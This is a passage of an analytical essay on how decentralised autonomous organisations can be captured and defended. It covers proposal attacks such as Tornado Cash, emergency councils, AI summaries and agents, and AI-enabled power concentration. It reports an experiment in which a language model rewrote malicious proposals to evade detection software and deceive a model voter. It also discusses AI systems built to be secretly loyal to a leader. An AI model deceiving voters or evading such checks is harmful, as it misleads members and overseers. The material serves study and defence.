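| A against B | A | C against A | C |

The chair holds back the favoured option until the only one that could beat it has lost. Members who see this coming can vote tactically. In the first order, member 2 could vote for C instead of B, because B would go on to lose to A, which member 2 likes least. C would then win. But a chair who wants A and expects tactical voting can start with C against A. Member 3 then votes for A to keep B from winning, and A wins.

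If members vote sincerely, the order of votes matters only when majority preferences form a circle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A). An option that would beat each of the others one-on-one wins in any order, though a chair could still keep it off the ballot.

Most DAO votes offer a choice between a single proposal and no change, which gives the proposer a different advantage. Suppose a DAO spends nothing on developers and most members would like to spend $1 million. They think $1.9 million is far too much, but slightly better than nothing. A proposer who wants as much as possible can ask for $1.9 million and win. If the rules allow it, someone else can protect the members by proposing $1 million.

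### Who decides what reaches a vote

In 13 of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues examined, only designated people can start a vote, so even members who hold a majority of the tokens cannot start one unless they belong to that group. In another 19, only members with a minimum stake can. Such thresholds keep out spam, but they also make small holders depend on larger ones. If the example fund required a million votes to make a proposal, each of its three largest voters could propose alone, while 667 small holders with 1,500 tokens each would have to give their votes to one delegate.

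Staff can also act as gatekeepers. At ENS, a paid contributor checks whether a draft meets the requirements before scheduling its first vote, according to Han and colleagues. MakerDAO lets anyone start a vote, but its governance website displays only proposals from its facilitators.

Members never get to vote on some decisions. Han and colleagues report that Uniswap Labs, a company, did most of the work on two major upgrades to the Uniswap exchange, and that the DAO neither proposed nor voted on them. A company may well design software better than several hundred thousand token holders would, but an assessor who measures only how Uniswap's tokens are distributed will not learn who made those decisions.

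Under optimistic governance, a proposal passes unless enough members object. Ballandies, Spychiger and colleagues (2026), in *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI*, note that this saves members' time but may leave contentious proposals with too little scrutiny. Low turnout makes these proposals harder to stop, although it hinders proposals that need a quorum. Lido and Frax, the two DAOs in Pahari and colleagues' sample that use the method, let only designated people make such proposals. This prevents strangers from wearing members out with a stream of bad proposals, but gives the designated people even more control.

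Timing can also help a proposal pass. When the Golden Boys narrowly won their vote at Compound, 82% of the votes in favour arrived in the last 34 minutes. Two earlier attempts had failed, which had probably led opponents to expect a third failure. An attacker can also hide a malicious proposal among many others. Feichtinger and colleagues report that this happened at Synthetify, a DAO that had been inactive for months. *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that nobody stopped the proposal during its seven days of voting and that the DAO lost $230,000.

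### When the code does not match the description

A DAO proposal usually consists of a description for members to read and code for the blockchain to run, and nothing guarantees that the two match.

On 20 May 2023, an attacker took control of the governance of Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency payments to hide their origin. The newsletter writer Molly White reports that members had approved a proposal that would supposedly penalise cheating participants. It closely resembled one they had approved before, but contained an extra function that let the proposer replace the approved code after the vote. The replacement code gave the attacker 1.2 million votes, enough for a majority.

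The attacker took 483,000 of the DAO's tokens and sold most of them for about $890,000, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023). Fortune (2023) puts the total loss at more than $1 million. The attacker then proposed to give control back, and the proposal passed on 26 May by 517,000 votes to none. The other members could not have forced the return of control, because the attacker could outvote them. Measures of concentration would not have shown the risk beforehand, since the attacker had no majority until the earlier, malicious proposal passed.

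Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 33 documented attacks on DAOs since 2016 and concluded that a mismatch between text and code was central to 26 of them. Those 26 attacks caused losses of about $201 million, most of which probably came from the $182 million Beanstalk attack. The Beanstalk proposal claimed to donate money to Ukraine, but the attacker had borrowed a two-thirds majority and did not need to deceive anyone. The number of cases is therefore better evidence of how common deception is than the size of the losses.

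Members have trouble spotting a suspicious omission because even honest proposals often leave out what their code does. Ma and colleagues checked about 25,000 proposals and found that only 34% described any of the code's actions and about 10% explained them completely.

### Who can carry out or cancel a decision

Half of the DAOs in Pahari and colleagues' sample vote off the blockchain, so somebody has to carry out the results. Almost all of them use a multi-signature wallet for this, which is a shared account that makes a transaction only when enough of its key holders sign. If the key holders don't sign, the members' decision has no effect. Among DAOs that vote on the blockchain, 11 give a designated authority the power to veto proposals. Fifteen DAOs have nobody who can stop a malicious proposal.

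The power to block a proposal has saved several DAOs. Pahari and colleagues reviewed ten attacks in which someone acquired tokens to force a proposal through. Five failed, and in each of those a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. At the lending service Venus, most of the votes supported a proposal to take control of the treasury, but the veto holder cancelled it. The veto protected the members' money by overruling a majority of their votes, but a veto holder could also block a proposal that threatened only the holder. Aave has cancelled nine proposals after they passed. Such cancellations can be harmless, for example if market conditions have changed, so an assessor needs to read the reasons for each one.

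A veto also depends on someone paying attention. Yuan Finance had a veto holder who did not stop a malicious proposal.

Emergency powers extend beyond proposals and may let key holders pause a service, freeze an account or move stolen money. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) compares 52 uses of such powers.

| Who acted | Occasions | Usual time to contain the damage | Average success in containing it |
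|---|---|---|---|
| Small group of key holders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| Council or committee with a mandate | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| Members or the wider community | 5 | Days | 87.8% |

The success rates do not show that slower methods work better. Elem and Talmon point out that most of the five community decisions were about recovering money after a faster group had frozen it or negotiations had begun. The times are more useful because they explain why even DAOs that value decentralisation let a few people act without a vote.

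In April 2026, nine of the twelve members of Arbitrum's Security Council approved a freeze of 30,766 ether (Ethereum's currency), worth about $71 million, stolen from Kelp DAO (Traders Union, *Arbitrum locks more than 30,000 ETH stolen from Kelp DAO*, 2026). The council temporarily changed a contract that links Arbitrum to Ethereum, moved the money and restored the contract (Arbitrum Foundation, *Security Council Emergency Action*, 2026). On 30 October the council did the same with money from the hack of the exchange Binance, which Brooks values at $30 million in *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (2026).

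Only a vote of the DAO can release the frozen money. Binance asked for it back on 5 November and expected the process to take about 49 days, according to 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. A sponsor needs a million delegated tokens just to submit the formal proposal. By early December the release had 160.6 million votes in favour, above the required minimum of 150 million, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). A court could still intervene, and Binance has promised to halt the transfer if one forbids it.

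The council can act much faster than the members can undo its work. In October 2025 it completed an emergency software upgrade about two hours after the foundation asked for one, according to Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025). In May 2026 it repaired a flaw in the DAO's own timelock without a vote, according to another Arbitrum Foundation notice. None of this is evidence of capture, because the council froze stolen money and left its release to the members. But the power that lets nine people move a thief's money without consent would also let them move an honest user's. They could act in about two hours, while members would need seven weeks to reverse the action, and that gap is a rough guide to how much damage they could do in the meantime.

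Some holders of such powers have limited themselves. After a theft in November 2025, seven key holders at StakeWise, a service for earning rewards on cryptocurrency, recovered $20.7 million by destroying the tokens in the thief's account and issuing new ones. The team then started a vote on giving up this power. On the blockchain Sui, the operators who process transactions froze $162 million of stolen money, but nobody moved it until after a vote in which holders of 90.9% of the stake voted to recover it and the Sui Foundation abstained.

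In other DAOs, members may not know who has special powers. Ma and colleagues found functions controlled by unidentified parties in more than 600 of 16,427 DAOs. In one of them, mini dao, the developer could change the length of the voting period and the stake needed to make a proposal. Such a developer can shorten a vote so that it closes before opponents notice it, or raise the stake so high that no one else can propose anything.

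### Summaries, drafts and agents that carry out decisions

AI adds a step before the vote, because many members will read an AI-written summary instead of the proposal. Suppose a proposal pays a developer $1 million and, in its last paragraph, lets the developer choose who audits the work. A summary that mentions only the payment is accurate but leaves out the most important clause. In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Nathan Schneider criticises the expectation that AI summarisers will be neutral functionaries, because the leading models have biases from their training data and design.

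The example fund's largest voter can win a close vote by changing about one in nine of the small holders' "no" votes, so a slanted summary does not need to persuade many people. One summary on the voting page could reach all of those voters at once, without anyone having to persuade them individually.

AI can also rewrite a proposal to make it more deceptive. Cai and colleagues had a language model rewrite the descriptions of 84 malicious proposals that their detection software had caught. To succeed, the new text had to get past the software and still mislead a voter about what the code would do. About 20% of attempts succeeded when the model had only the published method, and about 30% when it had the software's exact instructions. The voter was another language model, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would be fooled. It is more relevant to AI delegates, which might read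 the text in a similar way.

An AI agent that carries out the result of a vote may have more discretion than a smart contract. Schneider proposes "constitutional agents" for online communities. Members would write their rules and values in ordinary language, and an agent with administrative powers would apply them. This would take power from the people who run the servers, and members could change the rules without knowing how to program. The agent could also help when someone obeys the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose, which is a common problem with rules written as code.

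But an agent's discretion gives people another way to influence the outcome. Suppose members vote to pay a contractor $100,000 "when the work is satisfactory". The agent has to decide what counts as satisfactory, so the contractor can still win or lose the money after the vote. Anyone who can edit the agent's instructions or choose the evidence it sees can influence that decision. Algithami adds that a language model may respond differently to identical inputs. Schneider suggests that a supermajority of members could overrule the agent. They would need to overrule a payment before the agent sends it.

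### Checking a proposal's text against its code

AI can also help members find out what a proposal really does. Cai and colleagues' detection software works in four steps:

1. It studies a DAO's past transactions to learn how the DAO votes and executes decisions.
2. It makes a copy of the blockchain as it stood just after someone submitted the proposal. On this copy it simulates the vote and runs the code, which produces a list of the code's actions.
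3. A language model looks for a passage in the description that justifies each action. For risky actions, such as moving tokens or transferring control, the passage must give an amount, an address or a named operation.
4. The software flags every action that lacks such a passage.

The third step makes a large difference. The researchers compared three ways of using the same model, GPT-4o, on 144 proposals.

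| Instruction to the model | Mismatches found | Flagged proposals that were real mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether the code does anything hidden or malicious | 46.6% | 61.2% |
| Find a passage that justifies each action | 83.0% | 83.9% |
| Do the same, with the stricter rule for risky actions | 100% | 79.3% |

A member who simply asks an AI assistant whether a proposal is safe is using something close to the first method, which missed more than half of the mismatches. Using a newer model does not reliably fix this. Claude Fable 5 found 35.1% of the mismatches when asked the simple question, but 85.7% when it had to justify each action.

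The complete system found 98.3% of the mismatches in a larger set of 3,864 past proposals, and 81.7% of its flags were correct. It missed about 15 mismatches and raised about 200 false alarms. The researchers accept the false alarms because a person can check a flagged proposal before it takes effect, while a missed one could empty a treasury. The model costs about 8 cents per proposal, so even a small DAO could afford the check.

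Cai and colleagues identified 69 proposals with clear malicious intent among more than 10,000 that had been executed, and the projects had confirmed nine of the 69. Another 475 were careless, with descriptions too incomplete for members to know what they were approving. The simulation worked for 89.3% of proposals. It covers only proposals that contain code, so it cannot check what the key holders of a multi-signature wallet will do after an off-chain vote.

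A simulation before the vote also cannot reveal code that the proposer substitutes afterwards, as happened at Tornado Cash. An earlier tool by Ma and colleagues checks separately whether a proposal's code can change. It flagged all 13 known attacks they tested it on.

Neither tool can show whether an accurately described proposal is good for the members. The Golden Boys stated in their Compound proposal where the tokens would go, so comparing its text with its code would not have revealed the danger.

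## How capture of one institution could lead to wider power

An assessor has to judge how much the capture of an institution would matter, as well as how easily a few people could capture it. That depends mainly on what the institution controls, whether members can leave, whether the captors can rewrite its rules, and which other bodies rely on it. If three voters capture a hobby club's DAO with $5,000 in its treasury, the members lose that money and can start another club, but the same three people could ruin the retirement of thousands who have never looked at the voting rules if they captured a pension fund.

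### Judging the stakes

The size of the treasury can be a poor guide to what an institution controls. The Los Angeles air quality board's vote on home heaters, for example, put lives at stake rather than a treasury. At Beanstalk, the damage was more than twice what the attacker gained. An assessor can list everything a bare majority can order, including changes to code that holds other people's deposits, and estimate the harm the worst item would do.

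Being able to leave limits the harm if members can take their share with them. In the example fund, each token represents 30 cents of the treasury. Suppose an attacker with 10 million tokens wins a vote to take the whole treasury, but members can cash in their tokens at that price during the timelock. If everyone else cashed in, only $3 million would remain for the attacker, who had paid $15 million for the tokens. But if only the members who voted against the proposal, with 10 million tokens between them, noticed in time and cashed in, they would save $3 million and the attacker would get $27 million.

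When members leave, the large holders who stay gain power, just as they do when turnout is low. Some people, such as members of a compulsory pension scheme, can't leave. Dissenters on Steem copied the blockchain and started again as Hive, but members of most institutions can't do this.

Actors who gain control of an institution's money but not its rules may lose the next vote. If the fund required two thirds of the votes to change a rule, its three largest voters, who cast 55%, could empty the treasury but would need help to abolish the small holders' votes.

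Other bodies may rely on an institution in which they have no vote. For example, a lending service may accept its token as collateral, or investors may follow its advice. In the earlier example of a proxy adviser with six asset managers as clients, whoever captured the adviser could move 24% of a company's votes without owning a share. Those who capture an institution can also spend its treasury on votes elsewhere. The fund's $30 million would pay for two more takeovers at $15 million each.

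### How control can reinforce itself

Many blockchain projects give newly created tokens to holders who stake their existing ones, which means locking them up for a time. This can slowly increase a large holder's share. Suppose a holder has 20 million of a DAO's 100 million tokens and stakes all of them, while the other holders stake half of theirs. If the DAO distributes 10 million new tokens in proportion to the amounts staked, the large holder receives about 3.3 million, and its share of all tokens rises from 20% to about 21.2%.

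| | Tokens before | Tokens staked | New tokens | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large holder | 20 million | 20 million | 3.33 million | 20% | 21.2% |
| Others who stake | 40 million | 40 million | 6.67 million | 40% | 42.4% |
| Others who don't | 40 million | none | none | 40% | 36.4% |

The large holder has a third of the staked tokens and so gets a third of the new ones. In general, if the supply grows by a fraction g and the other holders stake a fraction f of their tokens, a holder who starts with a share s and stakes everything ends the round with

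s × [1 + g / (s + f(1 − s))] / (1 + g).

If the supply grows by 10% every round and nobody changes their behaviour, the holder has 33.7% of the tokens after ten rounds and a majority after 21. In a DAO where only staked tokens carry votes, the holder starts with a third of the votes and has a majority after ten rounds.

In this process, a small holder who stakes everything gains share at the same rate as a large holder who does the same, while those who don't stake lose share. If everyone staked everything, f would be 1 and all shares would stay the same. AI agents that staked automatically for absent members could therefore stop the drift. The drift is also slow enough that, if each round takes a year, the other members have two decades to react.

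A rule change can work much faster. The holder could go from 20% to a majority in one step by passing a proposal that created just over 60 million tokens and gave them all to the holder. The Tornado Cash attacker used a similar method to gain 1.2 million votes. A proposal to double the staking reward would attract less suspicion, and would raise the holder's share to 22.2% after one round instead of 21.2%.

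Appointments can outlast the majority that made them. Suppose a DAO's security council has twelve members and needs nine signatures to act, as Arbitrum's does. A captor who fills four seats can block every emergency measure, because the other eight members can't reach nine. A captor who fills nine can use the council's powers at will. If the appointees serve fixed terms and nobody can dismiss them early, they keep these powers after the captor loses the next vote.

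### From institutions to societies

Several writers argue that AI could let a few people gain this kind of lasting control over a whole society. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs set three conditions for an extreme case. AI must enable a small group to acquire power, the group must use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The capture of a typical DAO does not meet the second condition, because it affects relatively few people and only part of their lives.

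*Extreme power concentration*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how power could become extremely concentrated through power grabs, economic forces or interference with what people know.

In a power grab, a small group uses AI to take control of an existing institution, such as a government. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, explains why this might become easier. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse an order, delay it or warn others. If AI systems replaced these people, a leader would no longer need their cooperation, and strikes would be much less effective. Someone could also build AI systems that appear to serve everyone but are secretly loyal to one person or group.

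The leader might not have to demand obedience to illegal orders in advance. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government buys military robots in a hurry during a crisis. Their developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't make clear which comes first. As a result, the robots would carry out an illegal order in some situations.

Forethought wrote in April 2025 that such coups would require AI far more capable than the systems of the time, able to outperform top human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. Part of that gap has since narrowed. *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay by Dean Ball of OpenAI, describes critical flaws that leading AI systems found that autumn in the internet's core infrastructure. But singular or secret loyalties would also require governments and armies to put AI in charge of essential work, which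 better models alone don't bring about.

A company or country could become so rich that it can buy or ignore existing institutions. Suppose a country that produces a quarter of the world's output grows by 30% a year while the rest of the world grows by 3%. It would out-produce everyone else combined within five years and account for more than 99% of output after 25. This assumes nobody copies its technology or otherwise catches up for a generation, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges many complications. Even without such a lead, a government could lose its reasons to serve voters if AI companies paid most of its taxes, because it would depend less on having healthy, productive citizens.

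Interference with what people know would make it harder to notice or resist the other two routes. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with a fictional company, Apex AI, which has three of the nine seats on a government council that controls American AI development. Apex also supplies the council's AI advisers, data analysis and security. When the president wants to block a merger that would benefit Apex, the council's economic models predict disaster and the plan is quietly dropped. Apex hardly needs a majority, because its systems draft most of the proposals and evaluate the options. 80,000 Hours considers this route the least studied and thinks it probably wouldn't be enough by itself.

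People could also lose influence without anyone planning it, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues have called gradual disempowerment. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises one such argument. Economies, states and cultures have always needed human work, thought and consent, so people could exert pressure by withdrawing their labour, buying elsewhere or voting. As AI replaces people in each of these roles, that pressure weakens. Each replacement may be sensible on its own, as it was when Michels's union members handed their wage talks to salaried officials.

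Delegation does not have to lead to a permanent loss of human influence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people may keep the right to decide, other systems to switch to, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The loss would be permanent only if all realistic means of restoring that influence also disappeared.

### The missing evidence

The claim that capture of DAOs could lead to capture of states rests on argument, not observation. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step of a pathway does not automatically support the whole pathway, and several steps in this one have little or no evidence.

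It is unclear whether captors would go on to a second institution. The attackers at Beanstalk and Tornado Cash took money, and the Tornado Cash attacker proposed giving control back. A captor with political aims might behave differently, but no DAO attacker is known to have used a captured treasury to take over a public body. 80,000 Hours itself says there might be a long path between seizing one institution and making all the important decisions about the future.

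States also differ from DAOs in how they carry out decisions. In many DAOs, code carries out votes automatically, but someone who wins control of a ministry still needs thousands of officials to follow orders. In effect, Forethought argues that AI could remove this difference and make states as easy to command as DAOs. No state has yet replaced its army and civil service with AI systems that obey one leader, so nobody knows how well such systems would work or whether soldiers and officials would let themselves be replaced.

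There is also little evidence that a lead in AI would last. The OECD found that the best model at a given price typically kept that position for only a few months. An AI system that greatly speeds up the development of its successors could make a lead last longer.

Permanence is the hardest link to test, because nobody can observe a permanent outcome in advance. The known takeovers of DAOs and blockchains were often short-lived or incomplete. Compound's members won a settlement within days, and Steem's dissenters left within weeks. But both groups could see what had happened and had somewhere else to go, which might not be true of citizens whose government, employers and news all depended on the same AI systems.

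### Objections

One objection 80,000 Hours raises to its own case is that power may stay spread out by default. If AI improves steadily and several companies remain closely matched, none gains an overwhelming advantage, and all their customers get capable systems. Voters, courts, the media and most people already in power would also resist a newcomer who threatened their position. OpenAI's November 2026 statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, likewise describes competition as a way to prevent a concentration of power.

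However, competition among companies addresses only part of the argument. Forethought thinks a serious risk of coups would remain even with several equally capable developers, because a head of state could buy loyal systems from any of them. Workers would lose their bargaining power whether one company or ten rivals automated their jobs. And the rivals may rent their compute from the same few owners.

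Another objection is that concentrated power, even on a large scale, need not be a catastrophe. AI might produce so much wealth that people with no political influence would still live better than the rich do today. A ruler who did not fear being overthrown would also have less reason to imprison critics. 80,000 Hours finds these arguments plausible but not compelling. People in such a society would depend on the goodwill of rulers they could not remove, and the rulers' mistakes and crimes would both be hard to correct.

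Efforts to prevent concentration of power can increase other risks. Competition between developers gives each a reason to neglect safety, a pressure that a single developer would not face. Wider access to the most capable models lets more people misuse them, for example to develop biological weapons. Stronger government oversight might stop a company from seizing power but make it easier for officials to do so. Publicizing the risk could increase it by convincing powerful people that their rivals were about to act. Some measures avoid these conflicts. For example, an audit that looks for tampering with a model's goals can detect both biases a company has secretly added and dangerous aims the model has developed on its own.

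### How experts rate the risk

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The experts rated 24 risks over the next five years, first assuming that governments and companies take no new measures against them and then assuming that they take practical, cost-effective ones. The table shows the four with the highest severity.

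| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures | Chance with practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

When the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5% included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8%. The experts also expected practical measures to reduce this risk less than the other three risks. One expert called it perhaps the most stubborn risk, because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to collect its benefits.

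The 18% covers more outcomes than a small group taking over a state. The study's definition of power centralisation includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion or the worldwide collapse of democracy. Experts could therefore have given the same answer whether they expected an expensive but reversible monopoly or a permanent dictatorship.

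The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.1% to 24.8%. Experts rated severity only for risks in their own fields, so between 34 and 163 of them rated each one. Saeri and colleagues add that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their peers, and that specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The survey is good evidence that many specialists take the risk seriously, but weak evidence of how likely it is.

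### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand decisions to AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees expected humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and thought that in many cases it should. She relied on unnamed sources, but also quoted public remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He had said in February that society would want to hand decisions to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

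Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". Neither named Anthropic. Dean Ball had already argued in a lecture at Harvard that the industry shared a "silent consensus" that AI would displace humans as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he explained that people in the industry agree this is inevitable, not that it is good.

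On the day of the Axios report, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing what they build. Axios stood by its report. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, sided with Amodei against the slogans.

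The stated positions are closer than the argument makes them seem. Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", and Altman also used "terrible idea" to describe a gradual handover of society's future. Amodei distinguishes governing from completing tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and he has mixed views on how far AI should take on such tasks.

That distinction is harder to apply inside an institution. An AI system that scores tenders completes a task, but it also determines who receives public money. A delegate that votes on its owner's instructions serves one person, but thousands of delegates running on the same model can decide what happens to the shared treasury.

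Keeping humans in control also does not settle which humans have control. Amodei's reference to democratic processes and OpenAI's reference to competition are partial answers to that question. In the example fund, humans would still be in control if the three largest voters decided everything and every AI delegate did exactly what its operator wanted.

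## Choosing defences and checking that they work

A defence protects an institution only if it fits the way someone could take control. For example, a secret ballot does not help against a buyer who owns a majority of the votes, nor does a waiting period for new tokens help when thousands of delegates run on the same model. Every defence also has some drawback for the members.

| Defence | Route it closes | Main cost | Evidence |
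|---|---|---|---|
| Early snapshots and holding periods | Borrowing votes, or buying and quickly reselling them | New members wait for their votes | Sound against flash loans, weaker against patient buyers |
| Timelocks | Surprise decisions | Urgent repairs take longer | Gave Compound's members time to respond |
| Higher turnout, quorums and majorities | Cheap purchases | High thresholds can block honest proposals | Mostly calculation |
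| Secret ballots | Payment for individual votes | Members cannot check their delegates | Mostly theory |
| Proof of personhood | One person with many accounts | Privacy, exclusion and a powerful issuer | Proven to limit wallet splitting, but people can sell credentials |
| Operator registration and limits | One operator with many agents | Paperwork, and less choice of delegate | Little direct evidence |
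| A variety of models, with disclosure | Blocs that share a model | Some members must use a worse model | Laboratory experiments |
| A cap on AI votes | AI delegates deciding results | Small holders may lose votes | None, because no DAO enforces one |
| Two chambers | Capture by one group | Deadlock and upkeep | Optimism tried it and paused it |
| Rights to leave or fork | Trapping members and their money | Long-term funds can drain away | Worked for Steem's dissenters |

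### Making votes expensive to buy or borrow

A snapshot taken before voting starts blocks flash loans, which last for only one transaction. If the snapshot is also taken before a proposal is public, nobody can buy tokens in response to the proposal. But its author knows about it in advance and can buy tokens before the snapshot, while opponents learn of it too late to buy tokens to defeat it.

An institution can make early buying harder by basing each member's votes on their lowest balance over the previous 90 days. Borrowing 10 million of the example fund's tokens costs less than $3,000 for one day but about $247,000 for 90 days. That is still small compared with a $30 million treasury, so the main benefit is that members have three months to notice a large new holding. Bennett and colleagues judge that this rule deters opportunists but not an attacker who plans months ahead.

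A holding period after the vote matters just as much. The outsider who bought 10 million of the fund's tokens for $15 million lost $11.5 million by reselling them after the treasury was gone. An attacker who sold straight after the snapshot, before anyone noticed the proposal, might recover most of the $15 million and still have the votes. The fund could prevent this by locking any tokens used to vote for a large payment until the payment goes through, while leaving opponents free to sell theirs.

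A timelock helps only if somebody can act during the delay. Suppose a counter-proposal in the fund needs two days before voting, five days of voting and two days before it takes effect, or nine days in total. A two-day timelock is far too short for members to reverse a decision by another vote. A ten-day timelock is long enough, but it also delays security fixes, which is why many DAOs give emergency powers to a council.

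Higher turnout makes a takeover more expensive. At a constant price of $1 per token, an attacker facing 30 million opposing votes would have to spend as much as the treasury is worth. Under the earlier assumptions about rising prices and resale, about 19 million opposing votes would be enough. The largest voter already has 2.5 million votes, so deterring that voter would take almost 21 million votes from other members, about twice the fund's usual total.

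If a quorum counts votes on both sides, opponents can help a proposal pass by voting against it. Suppose the fund requires 12 million votes, an attacker has 7 million and opponents have 6 million. The proposal fails if the opponents don't vote, but passes if they do, because they bring the total to 13 million. Counting only votes in favour removes this problem. A quorum of 20 million votes in favour would raise the outsider's net cost to $33 million, but the fund usually gets only 10 million votes in all, so honest proposals would fail too.

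Requiring two thirds of the votes for large payments has the same effect on the outsider, who would need 20 million votes to beat 10 million. Honest proposals could still pass at the usual turnout. The rule is less effective against the largest voter, whose cost would rise from $6.1 million to about $17.6 million, still well below the value of the treasury. The rule would also let the two largest voters together block any large payment. Curve, a token exchange in Pahari and colleagues' sample, requires 51%, which hardly differs from a simple majority. Beanstalk required two thirds of the votes for its emergency function, but an attacker used a flash loan to get them, so a high threshold needs a snapshot as well.

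### Secret ballots

A secret ballot stops a briber from paying for individual votes only if voters cannot prove how they voted, even when they want to. Encrypting the votes is not enough if a voter can show the briber the key. One solution is to let voters replace their ballots as often as they like and to hide from outsiders which version counts. A bribed voter can then show the briber a "yes" vote and later replace it with a "no". Someone still has to hold the key that opens the ballots. Mathematical proofs can keep that person from miscounting, but not from seeing how people voted, so it is safer to divide the key among several people.

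Such a secret ballot defeats the almost free bribe that Dal Bó describes, but a briber can still pay for the result. In the fund, members lose 30 cents per token if the treasury is taken, so promising the three large voters slightly more than $1.65 million if the proposal passes would make them want it to pass. The secret ballot raises the price of the bribe from about $30 to $1.65 million, but the treasury is worth $30 million, so the attack would still be profitable. The ballot also fails against a Dark DAO in which holders hand over control of their voting keys, because the briber can then vote for them.

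Secret voting also gives members less reason to vote with influential people. Fábrega and colleagues cite interviews in which DAO members said they tended to do this to protect their own reputations.

With a secret ballot, members cannot check how their delegates vote, and researchers lose the records they need to find voting blocs. An institution could keep members' own votes secret but publish those of delegates, who act for other people. Bribers would then concentrate on delegates, so the largest delegates would need close attention. A secret ballot also does not limit the number of accounts a person can use. Bennett and colleagues point out that QV-net, a system for secret square-root voting, is as open to wallet splitting as public square-root voting.

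### How proof of personhood works

Bennett and colleagues name three systems that try to limit each person to one credential. Worldcoin uses biometrics (measurements of the body). BrightID examines who is connected to whom, because a group of fake accounts usually has few links to real people. Gitcoin Passport collects "stamps", which are pieces of evidence from other services that a real person is likely to have.

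A biometric system typically works like this:

1. A device scans the person's body, for example the iris of the eye, and turns the scan into a code.
2. The issuer compares the code with those of everyone already enrolled.
3. If no code is too similar, the issuer gives the person a credential.
4. In each vote, the person proves that they have a valid credential without revealing which one. The proof includes a marker that would be the same if they voted again, so the institution can reject a second vote.

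Errors in the comparison become more likely as more people enrol. If the chance of confusing two particular people is one in a billion and 10 million people are enrolled, a newcomer has about a 1% chance of being mistaken for one of them and turned away. The issuer can demand a closer match before it rejects anyone, but then more people will manage to enrol twice.

Some people cannot or will not enrol. If 5% of the fund's small holders did not, 150 members would lose their votes. Unlike a leaked password, a leaked iris scan is not easy to change. Allen and colleagues note that identity checks conflict with the privacy norms of blockchain communities, and that research has eased this conflict but not fully resolved it.

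The issuer also gains power over every institution that relies on its credentials. It could refuse someone, cancel their credential or invent people. If the fund gave each person one vote, an issuer that secretly created 3,004 credentials could outvote all 3,003 real voters. Accepting a credential from any of three issuers would reduce the damage from a refusal, but a person could then enrol with all three and vote three times. Requiring all three credentials would prevent this but exclude more people.

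### Why credentials don't stop people renting out their votes

A credential shows that an account belongs to a distinct person, but not that this person decides how the account votes. Someone can enrol honestly and then take money to let a stranger's AI agent use the credential.

If people rented out their credentials for $20 each, an attacker could rent 3,004 credentials for about $60,000. The rent would have to reach almost $10,000 per person before the total matched the fund's treasury. Bennett and colleagues therefore conclude that proof of personhood is necessary but not sufficient. It limits wallet splitting only while the credentials cost more than an attacker could gain by capturing the institution.

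Requiring a new scan for each vote would make renting harder, because the attacker would need thousands of people to turn up each time, but the attacker could pay them to do so. Refundable deposits are an even weaker defence. Bennett and colleagues observe that a deposit only ties up an attacker's money, and that confiscating it requires someone to establish who was behind the account.

Forcing an attacker to recruit 3,004 accomplices gives some protection, because any one of them might warn the members. Bennett and colleagues suggest an "identity quorum", under which a proposal needs both enough votes by stake and the support of a minimum number of verified people. If the fund required 1,000 verified supporters, its three largest voters could no longer pass a proposal by themselves.

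### Registering operators and limiting their votes

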